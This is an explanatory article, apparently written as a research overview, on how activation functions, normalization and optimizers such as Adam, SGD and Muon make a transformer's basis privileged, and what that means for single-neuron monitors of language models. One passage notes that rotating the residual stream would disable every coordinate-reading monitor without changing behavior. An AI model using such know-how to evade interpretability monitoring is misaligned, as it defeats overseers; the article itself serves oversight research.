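# How training choices make a neural network's basis privileged, and what this means for oversight

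## What a privileged basis is and how it is measured

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Writing the layer's state as a list requires choosing a set of axes, called a basis. A basis is privileged when something in the network's architecture or training treats those axes differently from randomly rotated ones. This matters for overseeing a language model by looking inside it, because a monitor could watch a single number in the list, such as unit 2,760, and raise an alarm when its value is high. Such a monitor needs no training and takes very little compute to run, but it works only if that unit's value means something on its own. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested single units as detectors of harmful text.

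### Activations, axes and features

The list of numbers at a layer is its activation vector, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Rotating the axes changes the numbers but not the arrow. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so rotating the axes until the first one points along the arrow changes its coordinates to (5, 0). The rotation loses no information, because rotating back recovers the original numbers.

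Researchers usually describe an activation vector in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Each feature usually corresponds to a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as a sum. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions. They found it hard to define a feature precisely, and settled loosely on a property that a large enough network would reliably have a neuron for. Defining it as any function of the input seemed too broad, and defining it as any property that people can understand seemed too narrow.

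Describing features as directions is only an approximation. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector, which is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behavior. The vector steered the model toward four different tasks when added at four different lengths. If direction alone determined the meaning, a longer vector should have produced more of the same behavior. Hewitt grants that linear methods often work well but objects to building intuitions on them.

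When a feature's direction lies along or close to one axis, the feature is basis-aligned, and one number gives its strength. When the direction is oblique, the feature spreads over many numbers, and reading it requires a weighted sum of them. A linear probe, which is a classifier trained on labeled examples, learns such a sum. Rotating the activations doesn't change what a linear probe can find, because applying the same rotation to its weights gives the same answer. Rotation does affect a unit-level monitor, which reads one or a few named units, because each unit then holds a mixture of all the old numbers.

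### Two places in a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, and in a transformer the question has a different answer in different places.

The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Its entries are the residual coordinates. Layers read and write the stream through full matrices, which can mix all the coordinates freely. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why this should leave the coordinates without special significance. Take any rotation R. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, and put the inverse rotation, Rᵀ, into every matrix that reads from it. Where a write followed by a read used to give W_read W_write, it now gives W_read Rᵀ R W_write, which is the same thing. The model computes the same function as before, yet all its residual coordinates have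 changed. Nothing in the function itself, then, picks out coordinate 2,760 over a random direction. (Some normalization layers depend slightly on the axes.)

The hidden layer of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) is different because an activation function is applied to each of its numbers separately. Each MLP layer in a transformer multiplies the residual vector by a matrix to get a new, usually longer list of numbers, applies the activation function to each one, and uses a second matrix to write the result back to the stream. A neuron is one entry of the hidden list, read after the activation function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition.

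These axes are special because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate (3, −1) by a quarter turn, we get (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (3, −1). The results differ, so ReLU is not rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating its input does not simply rotate its output. A network with a rotated hidden layer is therefore a different network. After the second matrix, the axes are no longer special. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, where that vector can point in any direction.

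Training can break a symmetry that the architecture leaves intact, and in practice it does. Trained transformers have outlier coordinates, which are residual stream coordinates whose values are consistently far larger than the rest. The main suspected cause is Adam, an optimizer that rescales the training step separately for each weight.

The privileged axes don't have to be the standard ones, in which the computer stores the numbers. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested activation functions built with privileged directions that seldom coincided with the standard axes, and found that activations lined up with the privileged directions. Different parts of a network may also privilege different bases and interfere with one another.

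### Privileged, aligned, interpretable

People discussing neurons often conflate three claims. The first is that the basis is privileged, meaning that something treats the axes differently from other directions. The second is that features are basis-aligned. The third and strongest, and the one an overseer needs, is that single units are interpretable, meaning that a person can say briefly and correctly what a unit's high value indicates.

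A layer with two ReLU neurons shows that a basis can be privileged even when features don't align with neurons. Suppose that French text adds (2, 1) to the activations and computer code adds (1, 2). The basis is privileged because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, but neither feature lies on an axis. Neuron 1 has an activation of 2 when only French is present at strength 1, and also when only code is present at strength 2. A later layer or a linear probe can recover the strength of French exactly by subtracting neuron 2 from twice neuron 1 and dividing by three, but a monitor on neuron 1 alone can't distinguish the two cases. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimal condition for asking whether neurons are interpretable, and warn that features often fail to align with neurons even when that condition holds.

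If French and chess notation both add (1, 0) and code adds (0, 1), every feature lies along an axis, but an overseer who sees a high value on neuron 1 can't tell whether it came from French or chess. This overlap may do the network little harm if later layers can tell the two apart by other information in the residual stream. Alignment with the axes can also fail to help because people may have no concept for the feature. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, which might represent a chemical structure that no one yet understands.

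A neuron can have a consistent effect on a model's output even when the inputs that activate it seem unrelated. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found an example in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. Neuron 2,760 adds the word "John" in two settings: where the text is about to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and where it is about to name the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. A hacking alarm based on this neuron's activation could be triggered by a question about the Bible.

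The opposite error is to conclude that an axis is special because its unit is interpretable. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images that most strongly activate single units with those that most strongly activate random directions. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, the images in each set seemed to share a meaning, such as a particular stroke. The paper concluded that the natural basis was no better than a random one for inspecting the network. *Network Dissection* (2017) used a more demanding test on an image classifier, rotating a layer's activations by increasing amounts and scoring the units for interpretability each time. The overall score fell, as expected if learning had settled on particular axes. It should have stayed level if understandable concepts lay in most directions. The later test deserves more weight because it scored units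 against a fixed set of labeled concepts, whereas a person looking at nine or ten digits can nearly always find something they have in common. Researchers who claim that a neuron is readable should therefore use random directions as a baseline.

### Superposition

A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic. The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Features that use these directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, others seem slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, representing more of them may be worth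 the interference.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers as about 0.31 on each neighbor, and a ReLU with a negative offset can remove small false readings of that size. A hidden layer has one axis per neuron, so if it represents more features than neurons in this way, some features have to lie off-axis however strongly the architecture favors alignment.

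The idea that large trained models work like this is still a hypothesis. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) take polysemantic neurons and superposition as their starting point in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the classic examples had more ordinary causes. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among MLP neurons. Part of the reason is that interference everywhere would create too much noise.

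The hypothesis nevertheless led many researchers to give up on neurons and train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks that rewrite activations as a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that concepts need not align with neurons, but find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the SAE dictionaries.

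### Kurtosis

Testing whether the axes stand out at all is much quicker than working out what units mean, because it only requires comparing the numbers in an activation vector with those that random axes would give.

Elhage and colleagues derive how activations would be distributed if every feature had a random direction. One can draw a random direction in d dimensions by taking d independent numbers from a Gaussian (the bell curve) and scaling the resulting vector to length 1, because a cloud of Gaussian points looks the same from every angle. The coordinates of a random direction therefore look like a Gaussian sample. The activation vector would be a sum of such samples, and since sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, its coordinates should look Gaussian too.

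Kurtosis is one way to check. It measures how heavy-tailed a set of values is, and for the entries x of one activation vector, with mean m, it is

kurtosis = average of (x − m)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − m)²]²

A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and kurtosis rises when a few values dominate. Elhage and colleagues compute it for each token (a word or piece of a word) and average over many tokens.

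Suppose a vector has 1,000 coordinates, one equal to 20 and the other 999 drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its mean is close enough to zero to ignore. The fourth power of 20 is 160,000, and the other coordinates contribute about 3 each, so the average fourth power is about 163, 98% of which comes from the single large coordinate. The squares add up to about 400 + 999, so their average is about 1.4, and 1.4 squared is about 1.96. The kurtosis is 163 ÷ 1.96, or about 83.

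Rotating the vector at random preserves its length but spreads out the 20, typically adding or subtracting about 20/√1000, or 0.63, at each coordinate. The thousand new numbers look like draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.18. The largest is probably around 4, and the kurtosis is about 3. The same thing happened to real activations when Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter transformer. The rotation changed their distribution from strongly heavy-tailed to one with a kurtosis almost exactly equal to 3.

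The max-to-median ratio is a more direct measure of the same thing. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) divide the largest absolute value in an activation vector by the median absolute value, and usually average the result over inputs. In the example, the median is about 0.67, so the ratio is about 30 before the rotation and about 5 after. The ratio works better for the residual stream than for a ReLU layer, where more than half of the neurons may be zero, making the median zero too.

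### What the numbers leave open

High kurtosis in the residual stream is good evidence that something favors the axes, but not that the large coordinates mean anything. If the coordinate in the example equals 20 on every input, it gives a monitor no information about the text. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) observed something similar in language models. The same coordinates were outliers whatever the input, which led them to suspect that the outliers were an artifact of the optimizer rather than a meaningful feature. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) uses kurtosis only to measure the size of outliers and uses separate statistics for their structure, including the share of layers in which the same coordinate is the largest outlier.

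The baseline kurtosis of 3 is wrong for MLP neurons. Applying a ReLU to Gaussian values gives a kurtosis of about 5.4, so an untrained layer with random weights already exceeds 3.

A kurtosis of 3 is weak evidence that the basis is not privileged. If a layer had 1,000 features, each on its own axis, and their strengths happened to follow a Gaussian, every unit would be meaningful and the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it is common, since they expect many features to be sparse. However, averaging kurtosis over tokens can hide sparse features. If a basis-aligned feature appears on one token in 10,000 and raises the kurtosis to 83 there, while every other token gives 3, the average is 3.008. A feature that signals rare, dangerous behavior could therefore have its own unit and have no noticeable effect on the statistic. Kurtosis along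 the standard axes can also easily miss a privileged basis that points in other directions.

Comparing kurtosis figures between papers is risky because papers define kurtosis differently. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, use excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a Gaussian scores 0. The measure from He and colleagues is the uncentered kurtosis of the units' root-mean-square values, each taken over all inputs. It ranges from 1, when all units are equally active, up to the number of units. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports a weighted mean over layers of the kurtosis of activation channels.

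The difference is more than a change of scale. The table gives the measures for the 1,000-coordinate example, assuming many inputs. In the last column, the coordinate that takes the value 20 is picked at random for each input, with every coordinate equally likely.

| Measure | Same coordinate at 20 on every input | The same, after a random rotation | A different coordinate at 20 on each input |
|---|---|---|---|
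| Kurtosis per token, averaged | 83 | 3 | 83 |
| Excess kurtosis | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Kurtosis of root-mean-square values (He and colleagues) | 82 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 30 | 5 | 30 |

The measure that He and colleagues use detects units that are always large, as intended. It misses the pattern in the last column, where many units each respond strongly to a few inputs. A unit-level monitor would depend on that pattern. Kurtosis per token detects both patterns but does not distinguish between them.

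Kurtosis also depends on the model's width and on which tokens are measured. Kaul and colleagues show that when one coordinate dominates, kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so a wide model can score higher than a narrow one even if its activations are no more lopsided. In their conventionally trained GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, average kurtosis was 1,656.5 on the first token of a text and 351.9 on the tokens after it.

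## Theory: which parts of a network and its training prefer particular axes

A basis can be privileged only if some step in running or training the network gives a different result when the axes are rotated. We can therefore check whether each step is rotation-equivariant. If every step that affects a layer is rotation-equivariant, that layer's axes can be special only by chance.

A step that fails the test may be part of the function the model computes, so that rotating the layer would change the model's behavior. Or it may affect only how training proceeds, in which case the finished model can be rotated without changing what it does.

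### Activation functions and gates

ReLU is not rotation-equivariant, and the next weight matrix can't correct for this, because rotating the input changes which information ReLU discards. For example, ReLU maps both (1, −1) and (1, −5) to (1, 0), so no matrix applied afterwards can separate them. If we first rotate them by 45 degrees counterclockwise, ReLU maps them to (1.41, 0) and (4.24, 0), which are still distinct.

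In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which linear maps pass through an activation function, meaning that some other linear map applied afterwards has the same effect. For ReLU, these are the maps that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For the sigmoid function, they are the maps that only reorder the neurons. Rotations and reflections preserve lengths, so they can't rescale neurons, and the only ones that pass through either function are permutations of the axes. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) place GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in their most restrictive class, which allows only permutations.

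Godfrey and colleagues checked the result on a small image classifier. They applied either a random rotation or a random reordering and rescaling to one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The classifier lost significantly more accuracy after the rotation than after the reordering and rescaling.

Many current language models use a gated MLP such as SwiGLU, in which two matrices read the residual vector x and a neuron's value is a product:

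hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ) × uᵢ, with g = W_gate x and u = W_up x

SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU, but the entry-by-entry multiplication would fix the axes even without it. Multiplying (1, 1) by (1, −1) this way gives (1, −1), which has length 1.41. If we first rotate both inputs by 45 degrees, they become (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), and their product is (0, 0).

Gating lets us flip the sign of a neuron's row in W_up and of its column in the output matrix without changing the function the model computes. The flip reverses the sign of the neuron's value, so whether a SwiGLU neuron represents a feature with positive or negative values is arbitrary. Anyone who builds a monitor on it has to check both signs.

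### Reading, writing and normalizing the residual stream

A rotation of the residual stream cancels out between the matrices that write to it and those that read from it. However, most transformers normalize the vector between a write and the next read. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent language models, divides the vector by its root mean square. That value depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation doesn't change, so rotating and normalizing give the same result in either order.

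*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for whole models. If we rotate the embedding matrix, every matrix that reads or writes the stream, and the final output matrix, the model's outputs stay the same. The paper uses this to compress models by rotating the stream onto the directions in which activations vary most and deleting the rest. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B, an open-weight language model, and kept 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples. The rotation also works with gated MLPs, where *QuaRot* (2024) absorbs it into the gate and up matrices.

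*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that the allowed changes of basis differ within a single transformer block. The residual stream can be rotated in any way, and so can the queries and keys in the attention layer, but the MLP's hidden neurons can only be reordered.

LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, is a small exception because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing. Subtracting the mean turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), and a 45-degree rotation then gives (1.41, 0). If we rotate first, (3, 1) becomes (1.41, 2.83), and subtracting the mean then gives (−0.71, 0.71). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the subtraction singles out the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). This direction makes the same angle with every axis, so it gives no reason for coordinate 2,760 to differ from coordinate 2,761. Ashkboos and colleagues also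 show that we can move the subtraction into the preceding weight matrices, leaving a model with plain RMSNorm.

Both kinds of normalization usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale. The next weight matrix can absorb these scales in a finished model, but during training they are separate parameters. Rotating a set of unequal scales would produce a full matrix, which the architecture has no place to store. Training can therefore depend on the residual axes through these scales, regardless of the optimizer. *Privacy from Symmetry* avoids this dependence by giving RMSNorm one scale for all coordinates.

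### SGD

Let w be the list of all the network's weights and L(w) its loss, the error that training reduces. SGD computes the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Now suppose we describe the same weights in rotated coordinates, w′ = Rw. By the chain rule, the gradient in these coordinates is Rg, so SGD moves to

w′ − ηRg = Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg)

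This is the original step, rotated. The same holds for every later step, so the whole training run is a rotated version of the original. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) give this proof in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* and note that it extends to momentum, which steps along a running sum of past gradients.

Rotating the residual stream means rotating the columns of each matrix that writes to it and the rows of each matrix that reads from it, which leaves the loss unchanged. Leaving aside the normalization scales, if two SGD runs start from weights that differ by such a rotation and train on the same data, the models will compute the same function at every step, and their residual streams will differ by that same rotation throughout.

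If a network's initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, any rotation of them is exactly as likely. SGD is then as likely to produce a given model as any rotated version of it, so no residual coordinate has an advantage. Drawing the weights uniformly from an interval, another common choice, breaks this symmetry slightly, because the possible weights then fill a cube, which does not look the same from every angle.

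The argument does not apply to MLP neurons. Rotating a hidden layer changes the function and therefore the loss, so the neuron axes remain special under any optimizer, including SGD.

### Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight in proportion to m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting the averages at zero, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value, so every weight moves by the same amount and only the sign of the change depends on the gradient.

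Suppose the gradient is (3, 4). Ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign, Adam's first step is (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the first points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0) and Adam's step is (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. Rotating the axes has changed both the direction and the length of Adam's step. SGD's step stays the same, because (5, 0) in the rotated axes is (3, 4) in the original ones. The effect on length grows with the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, Adam's first step has length about 32 if the gradient is spread evenly over them and length 1 if it lies along one axis.

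*VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) described Adam's dependence on the choice of axes as a flaw and proposed a rotation-equivariant variant for geometry problems. It also suggested that networks trained with Adam might suffer from the same bias. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proved that Adam behaves the same way when the coordinates are permuted, but generally not when they are rotated. A version with one adaptive step size shared by all weights is equivariant to both permutations and rotations.

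*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives the most general treatment, proving that no rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each entry of the gradient can be equivariant. A zero gradient is the same in all axes, so φ(0) must be 0. For the gradient (r, 0), the rule therefore gives (φ(r), 0). Rotating the axes by an angle θ turns the gradient into (r cos θ, r sin θ), for which an equivariant rule would have to give (φ(r) cos θ, φ(r) sin θ). Comparing the first entries gives φ(r cos θ) = φ(r) cos θ for every θ. Since cos θ takes every value from −1 to 1, scaling the input by any number in that range must scale the output by the same number, so φ is linear and the rule is SGD. RMSProp and Lion fail to be equivariant for the same reason as Adam.

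Singh tested the theory with pairs of networks that initially computed the same function. An attention head scores pairs of tokens using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and rotating both leaves the product unchanged. Singh trained small transformers on modular addition alongside copies with rotated query and key matrices, using the same data in the same order. As a control, Singh also trained unrotated copies with a perturbation of about one part in ten million.

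With Adam, the rotated copies separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as the controls. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%. With SGD, or with Adam's step size shared across all weights, the rotated copies stayed as close as the controls. Adam also separated the pairs at the first update when training used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that learns a product of two small matrices. This is strong evidence that Adam's path depends on the axes, but it doesn't show that features end up along them.

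A smaller learning rate does not remove the dependence. When Singh fitted matrices to incomplete satellite and aerial images, Adam's solutions moved closer to those of gradient descent as the learning rate fell, but then stopped. The remaining distance was hundreds to thousands of times larger than the distance between two gradient descent runs.

The choice of axes can also change what a model learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, studied a classification problem in which Adam normally finds a curved boundary closer to the best possible one than gradient descent does. Rotating the data slightly made Adam settle on a straight boundary worse than gradient descent's.

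In transformers, Adam seems to benefit from the standard axes. Maes and colleagues rotated the gradients before passing them to Adam and rotated its updates back, leaving the network unchanged. Randomly rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and by 96% for an image transformer. The reason is unclear. Under one assumption in the literature, a limit on the largest gradient entry, the rotation should have helped, because it reduced that entry from 0.883 to 0.015. GPT-2 trained faster in axes computed from the gradient matrices than in the standard axes, so the standard axes aren't the best ones for Adam either.

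### Muon

Muon treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Any matrix can be written as G = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the singular values. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MuonQ*, describe Muon's update as UVᵀ, which is the same matrix with every singular value set to 1. (Muon applies this to a running sum of gradients, which rotates in the same way.)

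Let P be a rotation of the axes that the matrix writes to, and Q a rotation of the axes that it reads from. The gradient becomes

PGQᵀ = (PU)Σ(QV)ᵀ

and setting its singular values to 1 gives PUVᵀQᵀ, the original update with both rotations applied. Muon is therefore equivariant on both sides. In practice, it approximates UVᵀ by repeatedly combining products such as GGᵀG. These rotate in the same way, because the inner rotations cancel, so Singh's proof covers the approximation too. If we treat the gradient (3, 4) as a matrix with one row, its only singular value is 5 and Muon's step is (0.6, 0.8). In the axes where the gradient is (5, 0), the step is (1, 0), which maps back to (0.6, 0.8).

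Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, describe Muon as one of the new default optimizers and name DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. But a model described as trained with Muon may still have a privileged residual stream. Muon is designed for the weight matrices of hidden layers, and developers usually still train the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization scales with Adam. The embedding matrix writes to the residual stream and the output matrix reads from it, so Adam can still favor particular residual coordinates through both.

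### Weight decay, L1 penalties and rounding

Plain weight decay multiplies every weight by the same number slightly below 1. Shrinking and rotating the weights gives the same result in either order, so weight decay is equivariant. It can still affect how features line up with neurons when ReLU supplies the preferred axes. AdamW applies the decay separately from Adam's rescaling, so the decay stays equivariant. In the older practice, the decay term is added to the gradient and rescaled with it, so the decay depends on the axes too.

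An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The vector (3, 4) has a penalty of 7, but if the axes are rotated so that the same vector becomes (5, 0), the penalty is only 5. The sum of squares is 25 in both cases. For a vector of fixed length, the L1 penalty is lowest when the vector lies along an axis, so an L1 penalty on activations directly rewards basis-aligned representations.

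Rounding also depends on the axes. Rounding the vector (1, 1) to whole numbers leaves it unchanged. Rotating it by 45 degrees first gives (0, 1.41), which rounds to (0, 1), and rotating back gives (0.71, 0.71). Common number formats add to this dependence because they set the spacing between representable values by the largest entry, which a rotation changes.

| Ingredient | Place affected | Where the preference lies |
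|---|---|---|
| Activation function (ReLU, GELU) | MLP neurons | In the function |
| Product in a gated MLP (SwiGLU) | MLP neurons | In the function |
| Reading and writing matrices, RMSNorm without scales | Residual stream | No preference |
| Mean subtraction in LayerNorm | Residual stream | In the function, but for the all-ones direction, and removable by rewriting the weights |
| Learned normalization scales | Residual stream | In the training path |
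| SGD | Both | No preference |
| Adam, AdamW | Both | In the training path |
| Muon | Both | No preference, except through the parameters left to Adam |
| Plain weight decay | Both | No preference |
| L1 penalty | Whichever weights or activations it covers | In the training path |
| Rounding grid | Whichever numbers it rounds | In the function if the finished model uses it, otherwise in the training path |

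Someone who releases a model could rotate its residual stream first. This would leave the model's behavior unchanged but disable every monitor that reads a specific residual coordinate. Rotating the neurons would change the model's behavior, so the person could at most reorder or rescale them, and an overseer could undo that by matching each neuron's activations with the original model's.

### A theorem on hard tasks

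Symmetry arguments show which axes could be special. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove the stronger result that, under certain conditions, two networks that solve the same hard task must have the same neurons. Their motivation comes from neuroscience, where researchers comparing artificial networks with brains disagree about whether to match individual units or only weighted sums of them.

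They define two kinds of agreement between networks A and B. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant converts A's values at a layer into B's for every input in the task. In strong alignment, each neuron in A matches a distinct neuron in B, up to a rescaling. Both definitions use the values just before the activation function. In their first theorem, they prove that if the networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and the task uses the neurons in the earlier layer, those neurons are strongly aligned.

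The proof for ReLU relies on the bend in the function. Each neuron bends the layer's output along the boundary where its input crosses zero, and everything else in the step is linear. An invertible linear map can't create or remove a bend, so if such maps relate networks A and B both before and after the ReLU, their bends must fall in the same places. Two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other, so each bend identifies a matching pair of neurons. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for softplus, a smooth function with curvature instead of a bend.

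The hardness of a task, m, is the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of a given architecture can reach a given loss. A neuron counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its bend and its output affects the next layer. In a layer of d neurons, at least a fraction m/d must match, so a task that needs 600 of 1,000 neurons guarantees at least 60% agreement.

A second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer, rather than at adjacent layers. Its proof works backwards from there, layer by layer, to show that all the earlier layers have matching neurons. The networks must be minimal, meaning they have no redundant neurons, and the result can fail for a vanishingly small share of all possible weight settings.

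These assumptions are demanding. Real networks agree only approximately, and in the approximate version of the second theorem the error can grow at each layer. If the error doubled at each layer, ten layers would multiply the squared error by about a million, which could make the guarantee useless. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the growth factors for standard architectures. They also acknowledge that training might lead networks to the exceptional settings, though they see no reason to expect it.

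The main question is how large m/d is in practice. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be moderate or high, reasoning that language models keep improving as they grow and so must be using the extra neurons. But m is the smallest number of neurons that would suffice, and a model can use many more than that. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring m/d by pruning neurons or retraining narrower networks.

An earlier experiment by Godfrey and colleagues suggests that the neurons of separately trained networks match substantially but not completely. They joined the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another, trained from a different random start. When they only reordered and rescaled neurons at the join, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers. An unrestricted linear map did noticeably better, so one network's neurons were not just reordered and rescaled versions of the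 other's.

For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi reach the same conclusion as the symmetry arguments about which parts have privileged axes. The first theorem holds for the hidden neurons of the MLP layers and for whole attention heads, though the coordinates inside each head remain arbitrary. It fails for residual coordinates, since two equivalent networks can have entirely different ones. Yamins and Nayebi suggest this is why a study of image transformers that compared residual coordinates found little sign of shared axes.

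### From broken symmetry to aligned features

Symmetry arguments are best at ruling out causes of a privileged basis. If every ingredient checked is equivariant and a residual coordinate still stands out in run after run, some unchecked ingredient must break the symmetry. When an ingredient breaks the symmetry, the argument can't be used to predict how large the effect will be. Adam, for example, breaks it for any value of ε, but if ε is much larger than √v, the update is almost exactly m/ε, which is SGD with momentum.

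Singh showed the same thing by building a series of optimizers between Adam and the version with one shared step size. All but the last fail the test. When Singh used them to recover a hidden matrix from incomplete measurements, the error fell steadily along the series, from 0.576 to 0.201. The broken symmetry explained only part of this difference, since a variant that restored equivariance but kept separate step sizes for different rows of the matrix closed only about 30% of the gap.

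We also can't tell from the argument which directions will benefit. Adam's first step for the gradient (3, 4) was (1, 1), which is as far as possible from both axes. From this step alone, we might expect features along the diagonals, not the single very large coordinates that appear in trained transformers. To explain those, we need a theory of how the steps add up over a training run, or experiments that change one factor at a time.

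A guarantee that networks learn the same neurons would not establish what those neurons represent. If two networks both learned the earlier example layer, in which French text and computer code each activate both neurons, their neurons would match perfectly, but monitoring either neuron alone still wouldn't distinguish French from code.

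## Training experiments on the optimizer: Adam, SGD and Muon

Researchers test whether Adam produces the very large activation values in trained transformers by training copies of a model that differ in one respect and comparing their activations. Since 2023 they have varied the optimizer, the normalization layers and the axes in which the optimizer works.

### Ruling out normalization and rounding

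Tim Dettmers had found that a few residual coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their 200-million-parameter model. They ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 coordinates, with more in later layers. Other thresholds gave similar results.

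They first suspected LayerNorm, because it subtracts the mean and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. They trained a model with a version that skips the subtraction and uses one scale for all coordinates, so that it works the same however the axes are rotated. The new model performed as well as the original. Its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed, so LayerNorm's dependence on the axes couldn't be the cause.

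Elhage and colleagues next tested whether rounding could explain the privileged basis. Computers store activations in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, for example, 1,000 + 1.23 rounds to 1,000, so the small number is lost. A network might avoid such errors by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If the model relied on this, rotating it should increase the loss, because a rotation mixes large and small features in every coordinate. The researchers rotated every matrix in the trained model that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The change in loss was tiny, and much smaller than the difference between training runs with different random starts.

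Rounding might still matter during training, when gradients also span many orders of magnitude. To check, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. The "shared rotation" model applied the same rotation to every layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, then applied the inverse rotation before the next layer read the stream.

This separates two sets of axes that normally coincide. The model adds the layers' outputs in the stream's axes, but the layers compute in the axes of the weight matrices, and Adam updates their weights in those axes too. If rounding in the sums caused the outliers, they should lie along the stream's axes. But kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in the stream's axes, while the tails in the axes of the weight matrices were about as heavy as in the ordinary model.

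In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared their axes. Kurtosis in the residual stream was again almost exactly 3. Even in the axes that each MLP layer used, the activations had only small tails, mostly in early layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that a single layer has only a small effect and that large outliers appear when all the layers push along the same axes. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer doesn't need a privileged residual basis to train well.

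Adam was now the strongest remaining candidate among the steps that depended on the axes. Elhage and colleagues named it as the cause only provisionally, because they had reached it by elimination and could not rule out an unidentified mechanism.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

A more direct test is to replace Adam with SGD and keep everything else the same. SGD trains transformers slowly, so this test is practical only with small models.

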